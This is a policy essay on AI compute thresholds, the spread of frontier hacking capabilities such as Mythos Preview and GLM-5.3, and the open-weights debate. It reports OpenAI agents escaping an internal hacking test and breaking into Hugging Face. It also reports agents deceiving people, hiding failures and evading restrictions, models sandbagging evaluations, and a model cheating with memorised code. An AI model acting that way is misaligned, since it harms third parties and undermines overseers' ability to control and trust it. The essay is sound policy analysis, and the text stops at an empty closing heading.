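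The steady count of 14 to 16 models a year largely reflects the simulation's assumptions. For every year from 2025 to 2028, the simulation draws the largest model's share of training compute from the same range and divides the rest in much the same way, so the number of models near the top should change little. The median for 2024 was 31 because the largest run in that year's data was unusually small. If the largest runs stopped growing, smaller developers would catch up and a relative threshold would cover many more of them.

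Kumar and Manning checked their method against the real counts for 2020 to 2023, and all of them fell within the 90% intervals. This is only weak support for the method, because they built it using data from the same years. The counts also don't translate directly into legal duties. Some of the AI models counted may never be available in the EU, and some companies that modify existing models may have duties too.

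Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by the start of 2027, compared with the other study's median of 24. It projects more than 200 by the start of 2030, with low and high scenarios of 61 and 528. Both studies use the same database, so their similar figures aren't independent confirmation.

In April 2025, an estimated two public models had been trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and about 30 with more than 10<sup>25</sup>. Counting has become harder since then because many leading developers don't publish their training compute, and there doesn't appear to be a reliable public count for late 2026.

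### One hazard under four designs

To compare the designs, suppose that in 2026 a model needs 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training to have some dangerous skill, and that better methods cut that requirement by two-thirds each year. The largest training run is 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 2026 and grows fivefold a year. The relative threshold is a tenth of the largest run.

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
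| Compute the hazard needs | 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> | 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Largest run | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 2.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 1.25 × 10<sup>28</sup> |
| Relative line | 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 1.25 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
| Dangerous models below the relative line | None | 10<sup>26</sup> to 2.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 1.25 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
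| Dangerous models below a fixed line of 10<sup>26</sup> | None | None | 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> |

In 2026 the relative line works well, with a wide margin of safety. By 2027 a new model trained on 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP has the dangerous skill but escapes the law. The relative line passes the hazard when:

(5 × 10<sup>25</sup>) × 5<sup>t</sup> = (3 × 10<sup>26</sup>) / 3<sup>t</sup>

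Solving for t gives ln 6 / ln 15 years, or about eight months. If the compute needed fell tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess for general capabilities, t would be five and a half months.

A threshold set relative to the frontier fails quickly because it rises while the compute needed to produce the hazard falls. A fixed threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP covers every dangerous model until 2027. The EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would do so for about three years, but in 2026 it would also cover models trained with only a thirtieth of the compute needed to produce the hazard.

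A fixed-hazard threshold would continue to cover every dangerous model, if the tests worked, but many developers could eventually cross it. At DeepSeek-V3's reported cost per operation, the necessary training run would cost about $480 million in 2026, $54 million in 2028 and $6 million in 2030. Kumar and Manning's medians suggest that 34 to 48 new models would be large enough in 2028, compared with about 23 in 2027. Many more companies could afford the training run in 2030, though some wouldn't know the best methods.

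A company line could cover one dangerous model and miss another. Suppose two companies each train a model on 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 2027, and one spends $5 billion a year on research and development while the other spends $600 million. Both models have the dangerous skill, and both are below the relative line. The company line covers only the first company's model.

The example assumes that everyone has equally good methods and that the skill appears at an exact amount of compute, neither of which is true in practice. It also leaves out specialised models, which might need far less compute. More realistic assumptions would make the dates less precise, but a threshold that rises with the frontier would still move further above the amount of compute needed to create the hazard, which keeps falling.

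### Can regulators test for the danger itself?

A fixed-hazard threshold has the clearest justification because it applies when a model can do the harmful thing, but someone has to test whether the model can. Heim and Koessler point out that a small change in a test's wording can change the result, and that a developer could choose convenient tests or train a model to do badly on them. Proving that a model lacks a skill is also much harder than proving that it has one.

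Some hazards are harder to test for than others. In cyber security, testers can ask a model to attack a simulated network, and a working exploit shows that it can. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it can't. Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated attack once in ten attempts, so a tester who tried only three times would probably have missed it. In biology, testers can't safely ask anyone to build a weapon, so they have to rely on questions and harmless tasks that may not predict real danger.

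A capability threshold also needs a separate rule for which developers must test their models. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if the duty to test applied only to developers whose models had the dangerous capability, companies would have a reason not to investigate their own models. Testing every model in the world would solve this in theory, but it is impractical.

These difficulties are the main reason to prefer thresholds that move with the frontier. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) advised the European Commission on its compute threshold in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. They recommend using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to track a particular capability, because tracking a capability this way becomes harder as methods improve. A regulator can examine 20 models carefully, and the leading models are the most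 likely to have dangers that nobody has seen before.

A threshold that follows the frontier helps regulators discover a danger but is poorly suited to containing it. In the example, regulators would examine the dangerous models in 2026 and learn what they could do, but within a year they would stop covering new models with the same capability. The burden on small developers would stay low because the law would no longer impose any requirements on them.

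### Safeguards that depend on competitors

The safety policies that some developers have adopted typically use a fixed-hazard line, requiring stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of danger. But the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, which makes them partly relative to what competitors do. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

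The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a similar clause. Under it, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous capability without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. In that case, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate.

The marginal-risk argument makes some sense when anyone can already download an equally capable model. But the models have to be compared on the specific capability that the safeguards cover. Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models on ExploitBench, so its release would have been a poor reason to remove those models' safeguards on building exploits.

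Under these clauses, one careless release might also lead a second company to relax its safeguards, which a third could then cite as a reason to relax its own. A legal duty would prevent the companies it covers from lowering their safeguards together. But it wouldn't stop a developer outside the law from making the first careless release, and the companies that kept their safeguards could reasonably complain that they were losing customers to that developer.

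### Combining thresholds

Several proposals use more than one measure. Hooker suggests combining tests of performance and specific risks into an index, and setting the threshold at a percentile of the models released each year. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* also favours thresholds that move. An index would catch capable models that used little compute, but a percentile is still relative to other models, and it depends on which models the regulator counts. If the law covered the top 5% of 200 eligible releases, it would cover 10 models. Another 200 small models would raise that to 20 without any change at the frontier.

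Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a law that uses a model's compute to decide which companies to regulate, then covers everything those companies do. California already uses both compute and revenue to decide which developers have the heaviest duties. Requiring both keeps small companies out, but it also misses a dangerous model if its developer falls below either threshold. A law that applied when a developer crossed either threshold would miss fewer dangerous models but burden more companies.

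The most promising combination would use a relative line or a company line to select a few leading developers for broad testing, including tests for previously unseen dangers. When the tests revealed a serious hazard, the regulator would add a fixed-hazard line for it. Developers of smaller models would then have to test only for that hazard, and take precautions only if a model failed. A separate compute line could determine who had to run these tests, as long as the regulator lowered it as methods improved.

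In the example, regulators would discover the hazard in 2026 and lower the compute threshold for that test from 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> by 2027. If methods improved tenfold instead of threefold, regulators would need to lower it to 3 × 10<sup>25</sup>. They could guard against underestimating this progress by setting the threshold well below their best estimate of where the hazard begins and occasionally testing models below it. This design would still fail against developers abroad who ignored it, and it would become harder to run as the number of capable developers grew.

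Governments also need the power to change thresholds quickly. The EU Act requires the Commission to amend its threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but this could mean raising or lowering it. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which suggests raising the threshold as the frontier advances. It also requires the Commission to consider better algorithms, which let a smaller training run produce the same capability and so suggest lowering the threshold. In the example, a threshold that follows the frontier would be 37.5 times higher in 2028 than one that follows the hazard.

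The Act also mentions more efficient hardware. Heim and Koessler explain that cheaper chips allow more companies to train a model on 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP but don't make that model any more dangerous. That could be a reason to raise the threshold and spare small developers, but the government would be accepting more risk in exchange for less regulation.

Heim and Koessler thought regulators should check at least every couple of months whether a threshold needs changing. An annual review would be too slow in the example, where the relative threshold passes the hazard after eight months. But a training run can last for months, and frequent changes make it harder for a developer to know the rules before starting one. A published formula for moving the threshold would give developers more warning than surprise decisions would. Regulators would still need the power to override the formula when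 tests showed that a smaller model was dangerous.

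## How long does a capability stay with the regulated developers?

Regulated developers are the only ones with a new hacking capability for about four to seven months, and perhaps for a year or more after an unusually large jump. That gives the makers of widely used software time to fix many flaws, but it is probably too short for hospitals and other organisations that are slow to install updates. Nobody has measured the equivalent period for biological weapons. Harm from a developer's own AI agents doesn't depend on the capability spreading, so rules on that developer can keep working after it spreads.

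### The adaptation window

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls the time before a capability spreads an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she argues that governments can't keep a fixed level of capability away from malicious users indefinitely, because the cost of reproducing it falls so fast. She compares this with a world where nuclear weapons needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could start by watching a few enrichment plants, but would end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

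Toner would instead use the months before a capability spreads to prepare for it. She supports short delays to give people more time, and better forecasts of which dangerous capabilities are coming so that people can start sooner.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given AI capability once it has spread to a given extent. A bank that learns to restore its systems within an hour of an attack has adapted, even if just as many criminals have the model as before. Lennart Heim and Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the paper, also wrote some of the main papers on regulating developers. They see adaptation as a complement to such regulation, which they expect to become less practical as the number of developers grows.

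This suggests a simple test. Let W be the time between the day defenders can start preparing for a capability and the day attackers get it, and let D be the time the defence takes. The regulated developers have held the capability long enough if:

W > D

W can be much shorter than the time a developer has had the capability, because defenders can't prepare for something they don't know about. W can also end suddenly if, as Toner warns might happen, someone finds a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

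### Following one capability

The best-documented example is Claude Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, an Anthropic study (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), describes it as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. The table shows how that capability spread.

| Stage | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| First reached inside a developer | Some time before 7 April 2026 | Exact date unclear |
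| First release, under restrictions | 7 April 2026 | Known |
| Matched by a second closed developer | Between 23 April and September 2026 | Depends on the test |
| Matched by an open-weight model | About 28 August 2026 | Measured, but only for building exploits |
| Cheap enough for a small group | By late September 2026 on hosted services, perhaps 2027 on a home computer | First date measured, second extrapolated |

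For cyber misuse, regulators lose control of a capability when an open-weight model matches it. They keep control if a second closed developer reaches it under the same laws, because OpenAI can monitor and ban its customers just as Anthropic can. Their control weakens if the second developer is outside those laws, and it can end much earlier if someone steals the weights. Unskilled attackers may have to wait a little longer, until somebody builds the model into an easy-to-use program.

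Someone trying to make biological weapons may get the AI capability long before they have the materials and laboratory skill to use it. A developer's own agents, however, could cause harm as soon as the developer reaches the capability, before anyone else has it.

### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to selected defenders through its Project Glasswing programme. Epoch AI collected reports from several of them, including Mozilla, the internet company Cloudflare and the security company Palo Alto Networks. Mozilla thought the model was as good as elite security researchers, although the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of simulated attacks on its systems in under three weeks. Mythos Preview could also combine several minor flaws into one serious attack, which helped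 companies decide which minor flaws to fix.

AISI's tests are more independent than these impressions from Anthropic's partners. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack on Cooling Tower, one of AISI's simulated networks, in three of ten attempts. No other model had completed it. Anthropic reported that on CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks designed by the security company Irregular, Mythos Preview succeeded in 29.2% of runs and Anthropic's public model Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 16.6%.

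The version of Mythos Preview that Glasswing's partners received was much better at building exploits than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was released on 23 April and was only two to three months ahead of the previous trend on Epoch AI's cyber index. Some people thought OpenAI had matched Mythos Preview within weeks because GPT-5.5 did about as well on several tests. Epoch AI explains that some of those tests used an early version of Mythos Preview, and others were too easy to show differences between the best models.

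OpenAI had probably caught up by September. Its GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten Irregular scenarios, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. But that count isn't comparable with Mythos Preview's share of successful runs, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI had caught up or establish when.

### Had an open-weight model matched it by December 2026?

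Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview at building complete exploits, but probably not at hacking overall. Z.ai published the weights in late August, 4.7 months after Mythos Preview's release. It had voluntarily delayed publication by two weeks, about a tenth of that time.

Anthropic tested both models on ExploitBench. GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, as Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. The success rates were 12.2% and 13.7%. If every attempt was independent, the standard error of the difference is:

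√(0.122 × 0.878 / 410 + 0.137 × 0.863 / 410) ≈ 0.023

The difference between the models is 1.5 percentage points and the standard error is 2.3, so the test doesn't show which is better, and Mythos Preview could still be several points ahead. In an internal Anthropic test that required taking full control of a program, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos 6%. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never succeeded, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*.

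Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but other testers also found a large improvement. Japan's AI Safety Institute judged GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), an article on the news site 日本時事新聞. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks and put it about four months behind the leading American systems.

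Broader tests put GLM-5.3 further behind the closed models. Barry found a lag of six to seven months. Counted back from GLM-5.3's release, that would put it level with the closed models of January or February 2026, before Mythos Preview. It completed only three of Irregular's 13 scenarios, though this was the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model.

Even the ExploitBench results are mixed. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 scored almost 24 points below Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as only modestly better than Mythos Preview at this kind of work. ExploitBench normally gives credit for partial progress, whereas the 50 and 56 successes are complete exploits. GLM-5.3 may therefore complete nearly as many exploits as Mythos Preview but make less progress on the rest.

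Models can also score well by remembering code from their training data. Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular had seen closed models do this too. Since ExploitBench uses real past flaws in Chrome, memory could have helped both models there.

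GLM-5.3 also found flaws that nobody had known about, so memory can't explain all of its results. Working with Anthropic's researchers, it discovered several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an attack that could read any file on a victim's computer once the victim visited a malicious web page.

Kimi K3.1 Pro or Amazon Ergo may have matched Mythos Preview more broadly since then, but we can't tell without independent cyber tests of either model.

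### What the lags predicted

There are few published forecasts of when the skill would be matched. Anthropic had expected it to spread eventually, and AISI gave no date. But adding each measured lag to 7 April gives an implied date that can be compared with GLM-5.3's release.

| Lag | Implied match | For complete exploits | For hacking as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | August 2026 | Three weeks too early | Too early |
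| 7 months | November 2026 | More than two months too late | Unknown |
| 10 months | February 2027 | More than five months too late | Still possible |

The four-month lag did best for complete exploits, but this single case doesn't show that four months is the right figure for the next capability.

For hacking as a whole, the lag measured during ordinary progress could underestimate how long open-weight models will take to catch up after a sudden jump. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. If open-weight models reproduced that jump as quickly as they reproduced earlier progress, they would match Mythos Preview in October or November 2026. If they instead stayed six to seven months behind the old trend, they would need 13 or 14 months, until May or June 2027. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the size of the jump is 3 to 13 months, which would put that later date anywhere from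 January to December 2027.

Z.ai quickly reproduced the exploit-building part of the jump in GLM-5.3 without a new base model. eWeek reports that GLM-5.3 uses the same 700-billion-weight base as GLM-5.2, and that Z.ai credits all the improvement to more reinforcement learning and new training environments. This is close to what Toner feared. GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, so another company with enough computing power could have tried something similar.

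### How long do defenders need?

Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Programmers would have had to repair about 70 a day to fix that many in the 143 days before the release of GLM-5.3's weights. They also have to check that each report is real, test the repair and send it out, and users have to install it. The window was long enough to find many old flaws, but some of the fixes will have come too late.

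New flaws are a different problem, because programmers keep finding them after the window closes. Anthropic tested GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of the model, by giving it public information about a recently disclosed flaw in Chrome and another known flaw. It combined the two flaws into a working exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention, for $20.40. Once such a model is public, defenders may have less than a day between learning of a flaw and facing an attack, or no time at all in cases like the Firefox fixes that Epoch AI studied.

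Mozilla can speed up its updates within a few months if it decides to, but hospitals are slower. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic of open releases who says that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. If a hospital needs two years to replace old equipment, a five-month window covers about a fifth of that time.

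The window also helps only the defenders who have access. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe complains that restricting Mythos Preview kept it from most defenders while attackers got a nearly equivalent open-weight model. GLM-5.2 was well behind Mythos Preview at building exploits, so "nearly equivalent" is too strong, but his point about access is sound. W may have been close to zero for a small software company that Glasswing left out. Such a company can at least use open-weight models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents in July 2026.

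Biological defences take longer, although there are few good estimates of how long. Toner suggests extending the screening of DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for new diseases and developing broad treatments such as a universal flu vaccine. Buying equipment might take months, while developing a new kind of vaccine could take many years. Screening is technically simpler, but it depends on politics. President Biden's executive order on AI included screening rules, but President Trump later revoked the order.

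### Estimates for each hazard

| Hazard | How long the regime's hold lasts | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced cyber misuse | 4 to 7 months, perhaps 14 after a large jump | Measured up to 7 months, extrapolated beyond |
| Help for novices with biological weapons | 6 to 12 months | Extrapolated from general tests; the effect on real attacks is guesswork |
| Harm from a developer's own agents | Indefinite for regulated developers; others may run the same risk 4 to 10 months later | First part follows from the nature of the hazard, second extrapolated |

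The cyber estimate covers new skills such as building exploits, not the ordinary hacking that groups like Vapor Panda already do with AI. The biological estimate leaves out specialised design tools.

The window in which only closed models can give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats may already be over. In 2025 Toner thought it had just opened, because OpenAI had said its models were "on the cusp" of giving such help. If a closed model reached that point by the middle of 2025 and open-weight models trailed by six to ten months, they would have reached it in the first half of 2026. There doesn't appear to be a public test that could confirm this, and it is even less certain that a novice with such a model could do the laboratory work. But most of the defences Toner listed would have taken more than a year to put in place, so the regime would fail the test for this hazard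 unless the difficulty of the laboratory work still stops novices.

Harm from a developer's own agents is different because it can occur without anyone outside the company having the model. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face while the company was testing their hacking skills. A law on frontier developers could have applied to those tests whether or not Chinese companies had similar agents.

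Developers elsewhere, beyond the reach of American rules, may run the same risk later. Reuters found at least 20 studies in which agents based on Chinese models deceived people, hid failures or tried to get round restrictions, according to The Straits Times. None of these agents had escaped its operators' control, though some agents at American companies had. This may be because the Chinese agents were less capable or because their developers disclosed less.

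### Slowdowns and secrecy

A slowdown at the frontier lengthens the window only if it delays attackers more than it delays defenders. Suppose defenders normally get a capability five months before attackers. If the leading developers postpone the training run that produces it by six months, both groups get it six months later and the window is still five months. Defenders gain only if they know what is coming and start preparing early.

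Delaying the public release while giving defenders access could help more, because some followers learn from the leaders' models. Anthropic tried something like this with Mythos Preview, but Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 still matched its ability to build exploits in under five months. If Z.ai's account of its training is right, GLM-5.3 learned little from Mythos Preview. It may still have learned from other American models, so a broader delay might have gained more time.

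A longer pause would also let defenders work on fewer threats at once. If a defence takes 12 months to put in place and a new dangerous capability appears every four months, defenders must work on three defences at the same time. If a new capability appeared only every 12 months, they could finish each defence before starting the next. Toner is most pessimistic about a world where several such threats arrive together.

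Secrecy about internal models usually shortens the time defenders have before a capability spreads. For example, a developer might reach a dangerous capability in January, use the model privately, and tell defenders only in July. If an open-weight model matches it in September, defenders will have had two months' notice, although the developer had the capability for eight. Outsiders also couldn't have checked between January and July whether the developer's own agents were safe.

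Keeping a model private stops followers from copying its answers, but that helps little if they can make the same advance themselves, as DeepSeek did with R1. A developer could tell a regulator and a group of vetted security teams about the model in January, while keeping it from everyone else. This would preserve most of the benefit of secrecy without disadvantaging defenders.

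## What are developer rules still good for after a capability has spread?

Once open-weight models have a dangerous capability, rules on the companies that developed it first can no longer prevent its misuse. But a regulator can still require those companies to warn of new capabilities, test their next models, guard unreleased weights against theft, and control their own AI agents. Governments have to act elsewhere to address the misuse that is already possible, and there is little agreement about where.

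### What is lost and what remains

Anyone who can run GLM-5.3 can already build some working exploits. Requiring Anthropic to refuse requests for such exploits therefore no longer stops a determined attacker from building them, but the requirement still matters for anything Anthropic's next model can do that GLM-5.3 can't.

Toner's argument that governments can't contain a dangerous skill indefinitely applies to fixed levels of capability. She says it doesn't apply to "frontier targets", where a government focuses on the most advanced systems, or to the risk of losing control of AI.

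Tests of the next model provide early warning. Toner approves of trials in which developers measure how much a model helps people make biological weapons, because society can learn from the results what to prepare for.

Guarding unreleased weights stops theft from ending the adaptation window early. Guarding a model closely achieves little once an equally capable one is free to download, so the strictest security should apply to each new model in turn.

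### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test of their hacking skills and broke into the servers of Hugging Face. OpenAI was best placed to prevent this, so a rule on how developers isolate such tests would have applied to the right company. California's law, which requires reports on internal use, largely leaves such precautions to the developer.

People have used the incident to support quite different policies. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, argues that frontier developers should show they can contain their own agents before asking governments to restrict other people's open models. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* focuses on how Hugging Face defended itself. Its staff asked frontier models to help analyse the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests, so the staff used the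 open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own servers.

Both points are sound and compatible. A government could regulate internal tests strictly and also require developers to give vetted defenders fuller access. Vetting would have to happen in advance, though, because a company under attack can't wait for approval.

### Holding dangerous capabilities back

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made the best-known case for this approach in 2025. As Toner describes it, their strategy is to track advanced chips, protect the weights of models that people could misuse, and build safeguards into AI systems. It aims to keep terrorists and other malicious groups from getting such models, rather than to stay ahead of a rival power.

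The best argument for delaying a release is that a government can end the delay at any time but can't undo the release. This matters most where defences are slow to develop. In a statement published by Anthropic on 27 July 2026, Dario Amodei worries that a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while the defence would take years even in the best case.

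Amodei proposes stricter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He doesn't want to ban open-weight models, and calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also thinks barring American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to prevent misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate businesses.

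In the statement, he doesn't say what should happen to a model that fails. If failure blocked publication, the tests would amount to a ban on that model. Such a ban may be justified, but it is what many defenders of open weights fear. Amodei also accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective. He thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons, since a pandemic would harm it too.

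Anthropic sells closed models, and all three of Dario Amodei's proposals would hinder the Chinese companies that undercut it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that he rejects the accusation that Anthropic wants protection from competition. His opposition to a ban on Chinese models is some evidence for his denial, because a ban would have helped Anthropic.

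Holding a capability back for decades would become very intrusive, as Toner's comparison with uranium suggests. But she has found that many people who argue for nonproliferation only want something like a delay of a year or two in open releases, so that defenders can adapt. She supports limited delays too, so the practical disagreement can be smaller than it sounds.

### Using the time to prepare

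Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan would put most of the effort into resilience, the ability of a society to withstand attacks and recover from them. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they call nonproliferation "brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint". If nonproliferation were the main defence, one discovery that made training much cheaper could undo it. Better protection for hospitals would still help, whoever had the model.

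They also rely on history. Internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, and teenagers brought down major websites. The lasting response was better software, automatic testing and rewards for people who reported flaws, rather than limits on who could own a computer. Programs that search for flaws far faster than any human have been free for years. Defenders have made great use of them, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems.

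Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to pay for AI-assisted security testing of schools, hospitals and power grids, and to extend bug bounties beyond technology companies. Toner proposes training the operators of critical infrastructure and planning how to recover from a large attack. To protect against biological weapons, Kapoor and Narayanan propose screening DNA orders, tracking dangerous materials, and having trusted experts look for gaps in these controls.

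A simple calculation shows when this is better than delay. With D again for the time a defence takes and W for the time defenders have, people are exposed for:

exposure = D − W

If a hospital needs 24 months to prepare and gets five, it is exposed for 19 months. Delaying the model's release by three months reduces that to 16, but halving the hospital's preparation time reduces it to seven. For a browser maker that needs six months and gets five, the same three-month delay removes the exposure. Delay therefore works best for defenders who are nearly ready, and slow organisations need more help with preparation.

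The main weakness of resilience is that it requires many organisations to act, whereas a government can restrict a few companies by order. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government is bad at this kind of coordination. They also accept that restricting access may help briefly, and regard testing before release as a fairly mild intervention. Neither sells AI models, although Kapoor is a senior fellow at Mozilla, which has publicly defended open weights.

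### Releasing more open models

On 24 July 2026, after reports that officials might ban Chinese models, a group of companies published an open letter against restricting open weights. Constantin counted 25 signatories at first, none of them OpenAI, Google or Anthropic (*Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, 2026). OpenAI and Google joined within days, and Willison puts the total at 235 by early August (*Open letters about AI development*, 2026).

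Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) accepts that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Its signatories argue that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of similar ability, and that many independent researchers will find more weaknesses than one company's staff. They also think it is dangerous to depend on a few closed models, because a single theft or failure could then affect everyone. They ask the government to help start-ups and researchers get computing power, and to avoid premature restrictions.

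This argument is good when applied to cyber security, as Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 illustrates. It is much weaker for biology, which the letter never mentions. A hospital can use a model to find flaws in its software, but it would still need a vaccine against a pathogen that a terrorist made with the same model's help.

Most signatories would profit from open weights. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, Amazon and Microsoft rent out computers, Hugging Face distributes the files, and many start-ups want cheap models to build on. OpenAI and Google have more mixed interests because they depend on the same closed-model business as Anthropic, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). But the letter doesn't commit anyone to publish weights, so they gave up little by signing it.

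The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, proposes a more specific bargain. Frontier developers want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, theft and distillation. Congress would grant this protection to developers that agreed to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passed an independent risk evaluation.

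The think tank wants American models to replace Chinese ones, partly for security reasons. It cites a 2025 test by CAISI in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests after common jailbreaks, compared with 8% for American models. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as any DeepSeek model, so publishing weights doesn't have to mean weak protection. That resistance would help honest users but wouldn't stop attackers.

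The bargain may also be hard to strike. A model has to be good enough to beat Chinese competitors, safe enough to publish, and of little use to anyone copying the developer's best work. The Manhattan Institute admits that the range of models meeting all three requirements may be narrow.

*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) proposes instead that the US government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight models meet set performance and safety standards. Hedlin argues that this would also help negotiations with China, because both countries would have similar models to regulate.

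An objection to the whole approach is that free models discourage investment in better ones. In early 2025, Dean Ball thought the benefits of open weights still outweighed the risks, but he has since made this argument. He now works for OpenAI. Stout replies that the free operating system Linux didn't destroy the software industry, because companies made money from services and products built on it.

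### Regulating access and use

Stout's advice is to "police the API, not the model". An API is the interface through which software sends requests to a model. The company that runs it can see payments, suspicious accounts and patterns of questions long before a regulator can, so Stout thinks firms providing access can often prevent misuse at the lowest cost. He also thinks courts are more likely to uphold rules on services than a ban on a freely available model file.

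Regulating firms that provide access to models partly overlaps with regulating developers, because the firm providing access to a closed model is usually the frontier developer. It adds most when it covers independent companies that host open-weight models. It can't reach someone who runs a model on private machines, where only laws against the harmful act itself apply.

Restricting access can also hurt honest customers. Commerce's order of June 2026 kept Fable 5 from most of the world for almost three weeks, and the more powerful Mythos 5 was still limited to approved American institutions in July, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. President Macron of France warned that switching models off overnight would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies that rely on them. Companies that host Chinese models, including Amazon, Microsoft,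 Together AI and Fireworks, have their own reason to oppose strict rules. Those four all signed the July letter.

### Other places to intervene

| Control point | Hazard it reaches | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | New frontier models trained abroad | Models already published | Lost sales, and a stronger reason for China to make its own |
| Cloud hosts | Misuse of models too large for home computers | Private machines and uncooperative hosts | Customer checks and less privacy |
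| Download platforms | Easy access to a newly published dangerous model | Copies on other sites | The end of anonymous downloads, and disputes over free speech |
| DNA-synthesis firms | Biological attacks that need made-to-order DNA | Firms that don't screen | Screening costs and delays for researchers |
| Software maintainers | Cyberattacks that use flaws in their programs | Stolen passwords and users who don't update | Skilled work, which is often unpaid |
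| Users | Misuse by people who fear punishment | State-backed hackers and many terrorists | Policing, usually after the harm |

Toner thinks chip controls are useless for stopping someone with eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting how many companies can build frontier models. The controls can also encourage substitutes. Stout cites a study that found a 2007 American rule on exports to China reduced the restricted imports at first, but led Chinese firms to spend more on research and file more patents.

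Download platforms are a less promising place to act. Just Security warns that export controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are, which would destroy open access and do little about misuse at home. Putting a Chinese company on the Entity List wouldn't stop an American from downloading its model, and U.S. emergency-powers law exempts informational materials. It is also unclear whether model weights count as speech, but *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way.

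DNA screening and better software work whichever model an attacker uses, and even if the attacker uses none. Governments could introduce both without settling the argument about open weights. But apart from better software, none of the measures in the table would have done much to stop OpenAI's agents, so these measures can't replace rules on what developers do internally.

### What would change people's minds?

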